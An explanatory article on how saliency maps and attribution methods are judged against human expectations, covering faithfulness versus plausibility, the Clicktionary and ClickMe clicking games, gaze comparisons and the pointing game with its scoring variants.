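# Judging AI Explanations by What Experts Expect: Clicking Games, Pointing Games and the Assumption Behind Them

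## What a saliency map is, and two standards for judging it

A saliency map is a picture or list of scores that shows how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The scores usually appear as a heat map over a photograph or as shading on the words of a text. Researchers call the procedure that computes the scores an attribution method. Attribution methods make up a large part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to people. A doctor who sees a saliency map beside a model's diagnosis will naturally check whether the bright patch is on the lesion.

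Researchers have turned that glance into a measurement. They collect the regions or words that people, often specialists, consider important, sometimes from drawn outlines and sometimes from games in which players click on the parts of a picture that matter. They then score an attribution method by how closely its maps match those choices. But a model can reach the right answer in a way no specialist would. How much this undermines the measurement depends on what the map is for and what the researchers want the comparison to establish, and the literature has often been vague about both.

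### How a map comes about

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as one that takes a trained model f and an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns d numbers, each measuring how much one feature contributed to the prediction f(x). In an image, the features are pixels, and arranging the d numbers in the shape of the image gives the saliency map.

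Gradient methods compute how fast the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) drew their maps from the size of that rate of change in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Occlusion methods hide one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by sliding a grey square across photographs. Class activation mapping, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) presented in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, uses the coarse grids in a network's last convolutional layer, each of which shows where in the image one learned visual pattern occurs. It adds up the grids, weighting each by how much its pattern counts towards the class. The map for class c is M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), where fₖ is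 the k-th grid and wₖ is its weight for that class. Grad-CAM, a popular successor, gets the weights from gradients, so it also works on networks without the pooling layer that the original needed.

Some results are easy to interpret. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the right label dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". Other results are harder to interpret, because two reasonable ways of finding which part of an image the network relied on can disagree. In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, while the classification depended most on the wheel.

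A model small enough to work by hand shows how this can happen. Simonyan and colleagues motivated their method with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels; there, they thought, it was easy to see that the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, chose an example where it is not so easy. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

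C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

If the person puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the forecast is $105,000 + $10,000 = $115,000, and the attribution scores are as follows.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (change in C per extra dollar) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Occlusion (fall in C when the investment is zero) | 105,000 | 10,000 |

The gradient ranks x₂ first and the other two methods rank x₁ first. All three rankings are correct. An investor can use the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar, and either of the other two methods to see where the $115,000 came from.

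Those two rows agree only because the model is linear. Suppose instead that a spam filter outputs 1 when an email contains either "lottery" or "inheritance", and that a message contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so word-by-word occlusion gives each a score of zero, although together they account for the whole decision. A single number per feature can't fully describe this kind of interaction. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the contribution-measuring methods they studied can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features unless the model behaves linearly.

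### No answer key

Anyone can count a classifier's mistakes on labelled test images, but nobody has labelled the model's reasons. People want a saliency map because they don't know what the model relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that human judges cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings, and that for much the same reason nobody can write down the correct explanations to test against. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem when they built *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, which are models that work on linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. They point out that even when researchers construct a dataset around a known pattern, the model may have solved the task some other way. The exceptions are experiments in which someone plants a feature and then verifies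 that the model's decisions depend on it.

Wang and colleagues observe that a saliency map has d unknown scores but only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many maps fit. Researchers often respond by proposing axioms that any good method should satisfy. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at some baseline. The investor's scores of 105,000 and 10,000 do this when the baseline is nothing invested. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for a feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires that when two models are added together, their scores add too.

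Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that on a smooth model, any method satisfying these three axioms and a mild continuity condition must stay close to gradient × input, with the difference limited by the model's curvature. They conclude that the axioms are probably too restrictive. They also note that existing methods still give inconsistent scores for the same model and input, and that there is no consensus on what a correct explanation would be. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes evaluating faithfulness as an open validation problem for newer systems too, because every available proxy rests on its own assumptions and the verdicts can change with the task and the model.

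So people judge the map by whether it makes sense to them. Ancona and colleagues show how that can go wrong with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They compared two methods on an image of a zero. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the actual image, highlighted the empty space in the middle, but pixel-by-pixel occlusion did not. One might well prefer the Integrated Gradients map because it is less scattered and because an empty middle is a good clue that a digit is a zero.

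The researchers then deleted pixels in the order that each map ranked them. The occlusion ranking had the larger effect on the network's output at first, but the Integrated Gradients ranking overtook it after about twenty pixels. They concluded that occlusion better captures the effect of individual pixels, while Integrated Gradients better captures their joint effect. Nobody could have seen this difference by looking at the maps. An odd-looking map poses a similar problem, since it may come from a bad attribution method or from a good one applied to an odd model.

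### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually relied on, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that many authors conflated the two or didn't say which one they meant. It is not hard to construct a map that has either property without the other.

A saliency map can be faithful to a classifier and still look wrong. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a classifier deliberately trained badly, on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. A map that highlights the snow is faithful to this classifier,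 but anyone who knows wolves will find it absurd. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) notes that the snow map would score badly against an outline of the animal, although it is "correctly showing the reasoning of this bad classifier".

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that illustrates the reverse. It explains a text model's answers by shading random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The shading on right answers looks sensible, because content words are the kind that ought to matter, but it has no connection with the model's computation. People who use the system even make better decisions, because the explanations look silly when the model is wrong. A useful explanation is therefore not necessarily faithful either.

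How much this matters depends on who acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A map reduces a long computation to one number per feature and must lose information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which a given method misrepresents the model. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would prefer measures of how faithful a method is for particular models and kinds of input.

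### Coherence with prior knowledge

Plausibility is closely related to an older idea, Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which Miller (2018) describes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences. The theory consists of seven principles about how explanations relate to prior belief, and it implies that people more readily accept an explanation that is consistent with what they already believe. Other things being equal, simpler explanations, which cite fewer causes, are better, and so are more general ones, which cover more events.

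Read and Marcus-Newhall tested the last two preferences with stories such as one about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and suffers from nausea. Participants preferred the explanation that Cheryl is pregnant to one in which she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has caught a stomach virus. Because one pregnancy may be more likely than three coincidences, Lombrozo ran a similar experiment with base rates that made the separate causes jointly more probable than the single one. Participants still leaned towards the single cause, though less strongly than when they were given no base rates. Miller interprets this literature as showing that people do not always find the most probable explanation the best.

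These findings are about which explanations people accept. Applying the idea to a neural network requires a further assumption. People's knowledge of illness is evidence about Cheryl, but their knowledge of wolves is evidence about a wolf classifier only if the classifier uses the same features they do.

Nauta and colleagues, who cite Miller among their sources on coherence, list it as one of twelve properties of a good explanation. They call the set "Co-12" because each property's name begins with "Co". Correctness is their word for faithfulness, which they summarize as "nothing but the truth". Coherence means that an explanation agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs, or that users find it reasonable. They classify correctness under an explanation's content and coherence under its relation to the user, and they recommend measuring the two independently.

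They also reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only individual examples, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Studies with human subjects appeared in 22% of the papers, and fewer than a quarter of those studies used domain experts, or about one paper in twenty overall. Researchers had no correct explanations to compare against and relied heavily on expectations. Seventy-three papers measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Across all the papers, coherence and output-completeness (how far the explanation accounts for the model's output) came up most often, ahead of correctness.

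Usage of "coherence" still varies. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, adopts the Co-12 scheme but measures coherence as agreement between different explanation methods. Nauta and colleagues also list this measure, as a fallback for when no expected explanation exists. It differs from agreement with people, because two methods can agree with each other while both disagree with every expert.

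### Three questions behind one comparison

Suppose a team's saliency maps overlap well with the regions that experts marked. The team might conclude that the attribution method is accurate, that the model reasons as people do, or that people will accept the explanations. Each conclusion needs its own supporting premise.

**Is the explanation method accurate?** A map depends on the model as well as the method, so overlap with the experts' marks can count in favour of the method only if the model used what the experts marked. The wolf classifier did not. The best possible method would score badly on it, while a method that ignored the model and outlined the animal would score very well. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because such labels reflect human assumptions about what the model should do. They say a method should be able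 to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

**Does the model reason as people do?** By this standard, the snow map's low score is the right result. The standard assumes that the method is faithful, because otherwise the map is no evidence about the model. Rathee and colleagues take this view in *BAGEL*. They treat agreement with human rationales, the reasons people give for an answer, as a test of whether the model is right for the right reasons. They object to calling this agreement "accuracy", because an explanation can resemble human reasons without containing the model's own. They call the measure "plausibility", though Jacovi and Goldberg use that word to mean that an explanation is convincing.

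A single overlap score cannot test both the method and the model. Researchers must assume that the model is human-like to grade the method, or that the method is faithful to grade the model. If they assume neither, they learn little from a low score and not much more from a high one, because an unfaithful method may happen to highlight the same regions that people do.

**Will people accept the explanation?** This question needs neither assumption because it concerns only how people react. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility in this sense, as the power to convince someone of the model's prediction, whether or not the model is correct or the interpretation is faithful. The paper treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because persuasion is an aim of whoever gives the explanation.

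Acceptance can mean either believing the explanation or trusting the model. In the husky experiment, more than a third of the subjects trusted the classifier before they saw any explanations, and trust fell substantially afterwards. The subjects seem to have lost trust in the model because they believed the explanation.

Hase and Shen complain that researchers who make the comparison often don't say which of these conclusions they want to draw. In a review on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, they summarised 70 interpretability papers. They saw many papers that used human explanations as the "gold label" without saying whether the goal was plausible explanations or a model that reasons like a person. They think the second goal is often sensible, provided the explanations are faithful in the first place. But they worry that using resemblance to human explanations as a general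 measure of quality "may reward deceptive explanation methods", since it rates explanations by how convincing they are rather than how truthful.

Hase and Shen find that it is also unclear what an importance score describes. It might describe one trained model with fixed weights, the range of models that a training procedure tends to produce, or the task itself and the information that can solve it. Papers rarely distinguish between these. But an expert's markings seem to describe the task, since a zoologist can mark the parts of a photograph that identify a wolf without having seen the classifier. A researcher who uses those markings to grade one model's map is moving from a claim about wolves to a claim about a network, and needs to justify that step.

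## Clicktionary, ClickMe and other clicking games

"Clicking game" is a loose name for games that researchers use to find out which parts of a picture matter to people, and no paper seems to define it as a single test. In Clicktionary and its successor ClickMe, players click to show a partner enough of an object to recognise it. In *Lift-the-flap* (2019), people instead clicked on a blurred scene to uncover the surroundings of a hidden object that they had to guess, and they tended to click close to it. The pointing game has no players. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes it as an automatic test that counts a hit when the highest point of a saliency map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object.

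### A round of Clicktionary

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Clicktionary, a web game for two players. The teacher sees a 300-by-300-pixel photograph, and the student sees a blank square with a text box. The teacher clicks on whatever looks most informative and then moves the mouse as if painting. Every 50 to 300 milliseconds, the game shows the student another 18-by-18-pixel patch from under the cursor. The student types guesses until one is right ("dog" is enough for a border collie), and the players swap roles for the next picture. A game has 110 rounds and takes about 20 minutes. Pairs score better the fewer patches they need, and skipping a picture counts as 100 patches.

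Several rules prevent the teacher from passing hints in other ways. In Peekaboom, the older game that inspired Clicktionary, players could send each other visual hints or wait a long time between clicks. In Clicktionary, patches appear continuously from the first click until the student recognises the object. Each patch must lie close to the one before it, so the teacher can't scatter them across the picture. The student starts with a blank square rather than a blurred picture, so only the uncovered patches carry information.

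To turn the clicks into a human importance map, Linsley and colleagues counted how many patches each pair placed over each pixel and then averaged the counts over all the pairs:

H(p) = (1/N) Σᵢ bᵢ(p)

Here bᵢ(p) is the number of patches that pair i placed over pixel p, and N is the number of pairs. A pixel scores highly if many teachers uncovered it. In a picture of glasses, for instance, the frame scored higher than the lenses. The average does not depend on the order of the clicks, although teachers presumably click the most useful part first.

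The maps were fairly stable. Linsley and colleagues ran the game three times, with 46, 14 and 12 people. Each time, they split the players into random halves and compared the halves' average maps by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85. For the ten pictures used in both of the first two experiments, the correlation between the two sets of players was lower, at 0.55. More skilled pairs, who needed few patches, produced more concentrated maps than slower pairs and agreed with each other more.

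### ClickMe

Clicktionary needs two people online at once, and its inventors couldn't match enough pairs to cover more than a few hundred pictures. They wanted far more because they hoped to train networks on the maps. In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network so that one person could play alone.

A ClickMe player sees a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with the name of the object's category above it. The player's task is to paint over the parts that are most informative for recognising that category. The network receives only the painted parts, with each patch enlarged to about twice its size to give the network a chance of recognising the object within a few seconds. The round ends when the right category is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven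 seconds. Players earn points in proportion to the time left, and the researchers gave gift cards to the top scorers.

Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures. That is about 2.4 maps per picture, whereas the largest Clicktionary experiment had up to 23 pairs for each one. A figure caption in the paper gives 47% as the share of rounds that timed out, but the appendix gives it as the share of pictures that the network recognised. Either way, the network failed about half the time, and Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from those rounds too. A ClickMe map therefore records what a player thought would be enough for the network to recognise the picture, whether or not it was.

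Maps from two randomly chosen players who had painted the same picture had an agreement score of 0.58, after the researchers blurred the maps to reduce noise. Maps from players who had painted different pictures still scored 0.18, perhaps because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. On animals, players nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, and on vehicles they favoured parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which uses the same maps to compare networks with people, likewise notes that the maps cover the object rather than its context, and that they pick out its "front" or "face", whereas a segmentation map would cover the whole object.

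Linsley and colleagues then tested whether the painted parts help people recognise things. They showed 120 people 40 pictures of animals and 40 of other objects, such as couches and umbrellas. Each picture appeared for 400 milliseconds with only part of it visible, and participants had 550 milliseconds in all to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". The researchers chose the visible part using ClickMe maps for 60 participants. For the other 60, they used Salicon, a dataset of mouse movements that people made while looking at pictures with no particular task. The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible, while the Salicon group didn't reach its best until it saw the whole picture.

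This is good evidence that the painted parts are informative, but the test was rather easy to pass. The participants only had to spot animals, the ClickMe maps of animals concentrate on faces, and the comparison maps came from people who weren't trying to recognise anything. Comparing the painted parts with patches from elsewhere on the same animal would have been a better test of whether the players had found the best parts.

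### Human maps and network maps

Linsley and colleagues built Clicktionary to find out whether networks rely on the same parts of an image as people. They made saliency maps for VGG16, a widely used image classifier, and correlated them with the human importance maps. The closest match, with a correlation of 0.33, came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the network's output score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Maps from a sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, had a correlation of only 0.03. Class activation mapping had correlations of 0.10 and 0.06 in the first two experiments, even though Linsley and colleagues had picked the version of its weights that matched the human maps most closely.

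They concluded that people and networks reach similar accuracy by different visual strategies. These figures are weak support for that conclusion, though it may well be true. The scores of 0.33 and 0.03 both describe the same network, VGG16, one using LRP and the other using sensitivity analysis. The difference between them must therefore come from the attribution methods, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap between the network and people also comes from those methods.

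The human benchmark of 0.88 compares one average over many players with another, and averaging removes a lot of individual variation. When Linsley and colleagues compared players across experiments, on the ten shared pictures, they got 0.55. An LRP score of 0.33 is still lower, but the gap is much smaller than it is with 0.88.

### Whether the network partner biased the clicks

In ClickMe, unlike in Clicktionary, players might learn to paint whatever works for the computer, because they see which pictures it recognises. The maps would then partly reflect the network and could not serve as an independent standard for judging networks.

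Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to think this didn't happen. The average player saw 380 pictures from a pool of 1,000 categories and so had little chance to practise on any one category. Players also didn't know how the game displayed their patches to the network. The 200 most frequent players got the network to the right answer in 53.64% of rounds in the first half of their play and 53.61% in the second half. Their success rates in their first ten rounds (49.3%) and their next ten (52.2%) didn't differ significantly. The researchers also put the ten shared Clicktionary pictures into ClickMe, and the maps from the two games correlated at 0.59.

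The flat success rates are the most convincing evidence here. Players who had worked out what the network responded to should have improved, but the keenest players didn't. The correlation of 0.59 is weaker evidence because it comes from ten pictures, although it is about as high as the agreement between two runs of Clicktionary.

The network could still influence the maps in a simpler way. A ClickMe round stops when the network recognises the object, so the network's ability determines how much of the picture the player can paint. If the network can recognise a car from a wheel, the map will show little else. If it never recognises the car, the player has seven seconds to move on to the headlights and the bonnet. This would happen even if the player paid no attention to the network. The same happens in Clicktionary, but there a human student's recognition ends the round.

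### Enough to recognise, or actually used

A bigger problem is that these games measure which parts of a picture are enough for recognition, but people often describe the results as the features that humans *use*. A Clicktionary teacher has to decide what to show first to someone who can see none of the picture, and the face is an excellent choice. Someone looking at an ordinary photograph of a zebra sees all of it at once, so they may also use the stripes or the grassland to recognise it.

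The spam filter that reacts to either "lottery" or "inheritance" has the same structure. Someone who wanted to trigger it with as few words as possible would send only one of the two, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that the filter ignores the other. The test on 120 people only revealed the painted parts. To find out whether people need those parts, a researcher would have to hide them and see whether recognition suffers.

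People may also not know which parts of an image they use to recognize what it shows. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, point out that marking an image by hand is conscious and deliberate, while much of recognition is neither. Someone told to mark what matters for "lighthouse" may mark only the lighthouse and leave out the coastline that helped them identify it. For "desert", they may mark all the sand, although a small part of it would have been enough.

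### Clicks and gaze

Clicktionary maps have very little in common with gaze, so eye tracking may not be a substitute for them, even though it records what people look at without asking them. The maps' correlation was 0.14 with Salicon maps, which use mouse movements as a stand-in for eye movements, and 0.03 with the predictions of DeepGaze II, a model of where people look.

One might blame the mouse, but other experiments with clicks come much closer to gaze. Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues (2017), in *BubbleView*, showed people blurred pictures in which each click brought one small circle into focus. For a set of 51 photographs they told participants to click anywhere they wanted to look, for ten seconds per picture. The resulting maps correlated with real eye-tracking maps at 0.81. Clicks from about ten people predicted where viewers' eyes would land 78% as well as other viewers' eyes did.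 On charts and infographics, which participants had to describe in writing, the figure rose to about 90%. (Kim and colleagues used a different correlation measure from the Clicktionary researchers, so 0.81 and 0.14 aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to be the whole story.)

The purpose of the clicks is the more likely explanation. BubbleView participants click to find out what is under the blur, which is also why people move their eyes, while Clicktionary teachers can already see everything and click to inform someone else. Even clicks that imitate gaze are slower and more deliberate. Kim and colleagues counted 1.3 clicks a second, compared with 3.1 eye fixations, and for this reason they also call their results "importance maps". *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) adds that exploring a picture with a mouse produces more variation between people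 than eye tracking does.

Gaze is also an imperfect record of what people use, for reasons that Müller and colleagues list. People can grasp the general sense of a scene without moving their eyes. They look towards the middle of a picture whatever is there, and at faces even when they are irrelevant. They also look at places where an object might be but isn't.

Where people look also depends on their task. In *HSI*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 20 people who first viewed 160 pictures freely and then viewed them again while typing out why each one deserved its label. Their gaze was more focused when they had to explain. Yang and colleagues consider eye tracking during an explanation task more objective than marking by hand, and they used it to build a benchmark for saliency maps. But the benchmark includes only those of the 62 people in the full study whose gaze ranged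 more widely, because two data scientists judged their explanations to be better.

Müller and colleagues compared gaze and marking using the same 25 people and the same 60 pictures. The participants first sorted the pictures into categories while a camera tracked their eyes. They then repeated the task while deliberately looking at the areas that mattered most for their decision, which the researchers call gaze-pointing. Finally, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse. The researchers kept the top 5% of each combined map and measured how much these areas overlapped between pairs of maps. They did the same for Grad-CAM maps of a network trained to classify scenes.

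| Maps compared | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gaze and gaze-pointing | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Natural gaze and drawing | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Natural gaze and Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Drawing and Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

People's drawings and their gaze largely agree when one object defines the category, but hardly agree for a desert. Some participants outlined all the sand and others picked an arbitrary bit of it. Together they marked 60% of the average landscape, while natural gaze covered 23%. So an importance map of a windmill probably has a fairly definite meaning, but one of a desert may not. This is reassuring for Clicktionary and ClickMe, whose pictures mostly show objects, but a reason not to extend their results to scenes.

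The table also shows that how human-like the network looks depends on how the researchers collected the human maps. On lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM looks clearly more human-like when compared with people's drawings than with their eye movements. On landscapes the order is reversed, but the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. The measure of similarity matters too. When Müller and colleagues correlated the full maps instead of comparing the top 5%, drawing matched Grad-CAM better than gaze did on every kind of picture, including landscapes (0.55 against 0.30). They warn against choosing the collection method that gives the highest similarity, because that would be circular in a study of how similar people and networks are.

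### Letting the saliency map do the revealing

Some researchers let the attribution method choose which pixels to uncover and ask people to guess what the picture shows, instead of comparing the method's maps with maps collected from people. In the game Peekaboom, one player, Boom, reveals parts of a picture and another, Peek, guesses what it shows. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, gave Boom's role to an attribution method and hired about 3,200 crowd workers to play Peek.

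Lu and colleagues used 300 pictures of food and 950 of animals, with saliency maps from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A worker first saw the 5% of pixels that the method ranked highest, then chose from a list of labels or clicked "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the worker saw more pixels. The researchers plotted the share of correct answers against the share of the picture shown and scored each method by the area under that curve, which would be 1 if workers were right however little they saw. On the food pictures, Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.639. Three methods that derive their maps from pixel-level gradients scored lower, with guided backpropagation at 0.469, SmoothGrad at 0.425 and plain gradients at 0.396. Uncovering pixels at random scored 0.334. Grad-CAM also scored highest on the animal pictures, at 0.752.

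Lu and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM won because of the shape of its maps. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, so it uncovers connected regions, while the other methods tend to scatter their pixels. A person can recognize a cat's ear in one solid patch but may see only speckle when the same number of pixels is spread over the whole animal. A method can therefore do badly at this game because its maps are hard to read, even if they are accurate.

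One of the researchers' automatic comparison tests suggests that this matters. When they deleted the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest in the food pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell slightly less than when they deleted pixels at random. Three other automatic tests placed Grad-CAM first or second. Lu and colleagues handled such disagreements by treating the crowd's results as the truth and grading the automatic tests against them. This is sensible for finding maps that help people recognise things, but it makes little sense as a check on faithfulness, because the workers were guessing what was in the picture and their answers had no connection with what the network had used.

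Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, ran a similar game and added ClickMe maps as a human baseline. Players saw an almost black picture, and every four seconds a few more pixels appeared, in the order one of the maps ranked them. Players had a minute to type the name of the object. Seventy-six people registered and played 3,836 rounds with 102 pictures. The study compared the ClickMe maps with maps from LRP and occlusion, both applied to ResNet-50, and from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with learned examples.

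| Map that did the revealing | Rounds with a correct answer | Average pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | 88% | 4,662 |

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that the methods can explain a picture about as well as people can. ProtoPNet's lead is partly an artefact, since the researchers allowed it to uncover up to a sixth of the picture but usually limited LRP and occlusion to a tenth. The ClickMe maps were at a disadvantage because the dataset doesn't record the order in which players painted. Dawoud and colleagues therefore had to start with the most heavily painted pixels, which could be scattered specks. Even so, ClickMe needed the fewest pixels on 43 of the 102 pictures, more than any other method. The study also had no random baseline like the one in the crowd experiment, so it's hard to say how much any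 of the maps helped.

The maps worked about equally well even though they pointed to different places. LRP maps correlated only weakly with ClickMe maps, and occlusion and ProtoPNet maps often had no correlation with them or a slightly negative one. If people can recognise a shark from several different sets of pixels, the set that ClickMe players painted is one of several that would have worked. A network that relies on another set isn't making a mistake, but a saliency map that shows this accurately will still get a low score against the ClickMe map.

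Success at the reverse game doesn't show that a map is faithful, either. Dawoud and colleagues concede that uncovering only the top 10 to 15% of pixels may have hidden signs that the network relied on a quirk of the dataset. With the wolf classifier, a faithful map would uncover the snow first, and it would score badly because players who see only snow are unlikely to type "wolf".

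## Scoring a map against a marked region

Researchers who don't want to recruit players can reuse regions that someone has already marked. Large image collections come with boxes or outlines around the objects in each picture, and some medical collections come with outlines of tumours or lesions. A short program can then score thousands of saliency maps against these regions. It first has to reduce each map to a form it can compare with the marked region, and the same map can pass or fail depending on how this is done.

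### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to test how well a map picks out one kind of object in a crowded scene. The tester names a category that is present in the picture, such as "chair", and the attribution method produces a map for it. If the map's highest point lies on any marked chair, the method scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for each category is

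Acc = hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the mean over categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A method with 80 hits in 100 pictures of people and 1 hit in 5 pictures of toasters would score (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50, although 77% of its points were hits.

The tester supplies the category, so the map explains the network's score for "chair" even if the network would have labelled the object "table". This suited Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to compare maps rather than classifiers. Wang and colleagues' 2024 review describes a version in which the box must belong to a category that the network predicted correctly.

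Zhang and colleagues also widened every marked region by 15 pixels on every side, to be fair to class activation mapping, whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. They had resized the pictures to 224 pixels on that side, so each cell covered about 32 pixels, and 15 pixels was about half a cell. The widening makes small objects much easier to hit. An object 30 pixels square becomes a target 60 pixels square, with four times the area.

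The game is trivial when one object fills the picture, so Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for a "difficult" subset. For a given category, this subset contains pictures where the marked objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. They also included a baseline that always points at the middle of the picture. The table shows the percentage scores for maps of GoogleNet, an image classifier, on two standard collections. Their own method, contrastive excitation backprop, subtracts the evidence for "not a chair" from the evidence for "chair".

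| What chose the point | PASCAL VOC, all | PASCAL VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Pointing at the middle of every picture is enough to score 70% on PASCAL VOC, without using a network. LRP maps of an older network, CNN-S, scored slightly less, at 68.1%. The baseline is much lower on COCO, where many pictures contain several kinds of object and the annotators traced outlines instead of drawing boxes, so the empty corners of a box no longer count as hits.

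Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found in *There and Back Again* that Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 scored 90.3% on PASCAL VOC at the best layer, but at most layers did worse than the baseline of pointing at the middle of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole picture, which Rebuffi and colleagues think removes category information in earlier layers. A pointing-game score therefore measures a method only at the layer where it was applied.

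Some papers present the pointing game as a kind of human evaluation. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, calls it "human-centric", and *G-CAME* (2023), which introduces a method for such detectors, uses it "as a human evaluation metric". But the only people involved are the annotators, who marked where the objects were, not which features identify them. Zhang and colleagues show a picture in which their method pointed to the tap instead of the sink. They count this as a failure, caused by taps and sinks often appearing together, but if the network recognises sinks by their taps, the map is correct.

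*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that misses in general may be the most insightful cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. It also argues that the high scores of existing methods are evidence that classifiers rely on the objects to a significant degree. That seems fair, as long as "high" means well above the score for pointing at the middle of the image.

### One map, several scores

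Other scores use more of the map than its peak. To see how they differ, suppose a map has only 16 cells and a specialist has marked the middle four, shown here in bold. The weights add up to 20.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | **3** | **2** | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0.5 | **2** | **1** | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

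Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed an "energy-based pointing game", which measures how much of the map's weight lies in the marked region:

energy share = weight inside the region / total weight

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls the same ratio "relevance mass accuracy". *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) describes a nearly identical measure of the same name, which uses the object's outline rather than a box. A 9-by-9-pixel kernel widens the outline by about four pixels on each side, because the edges of an object may also matter for recognising it.

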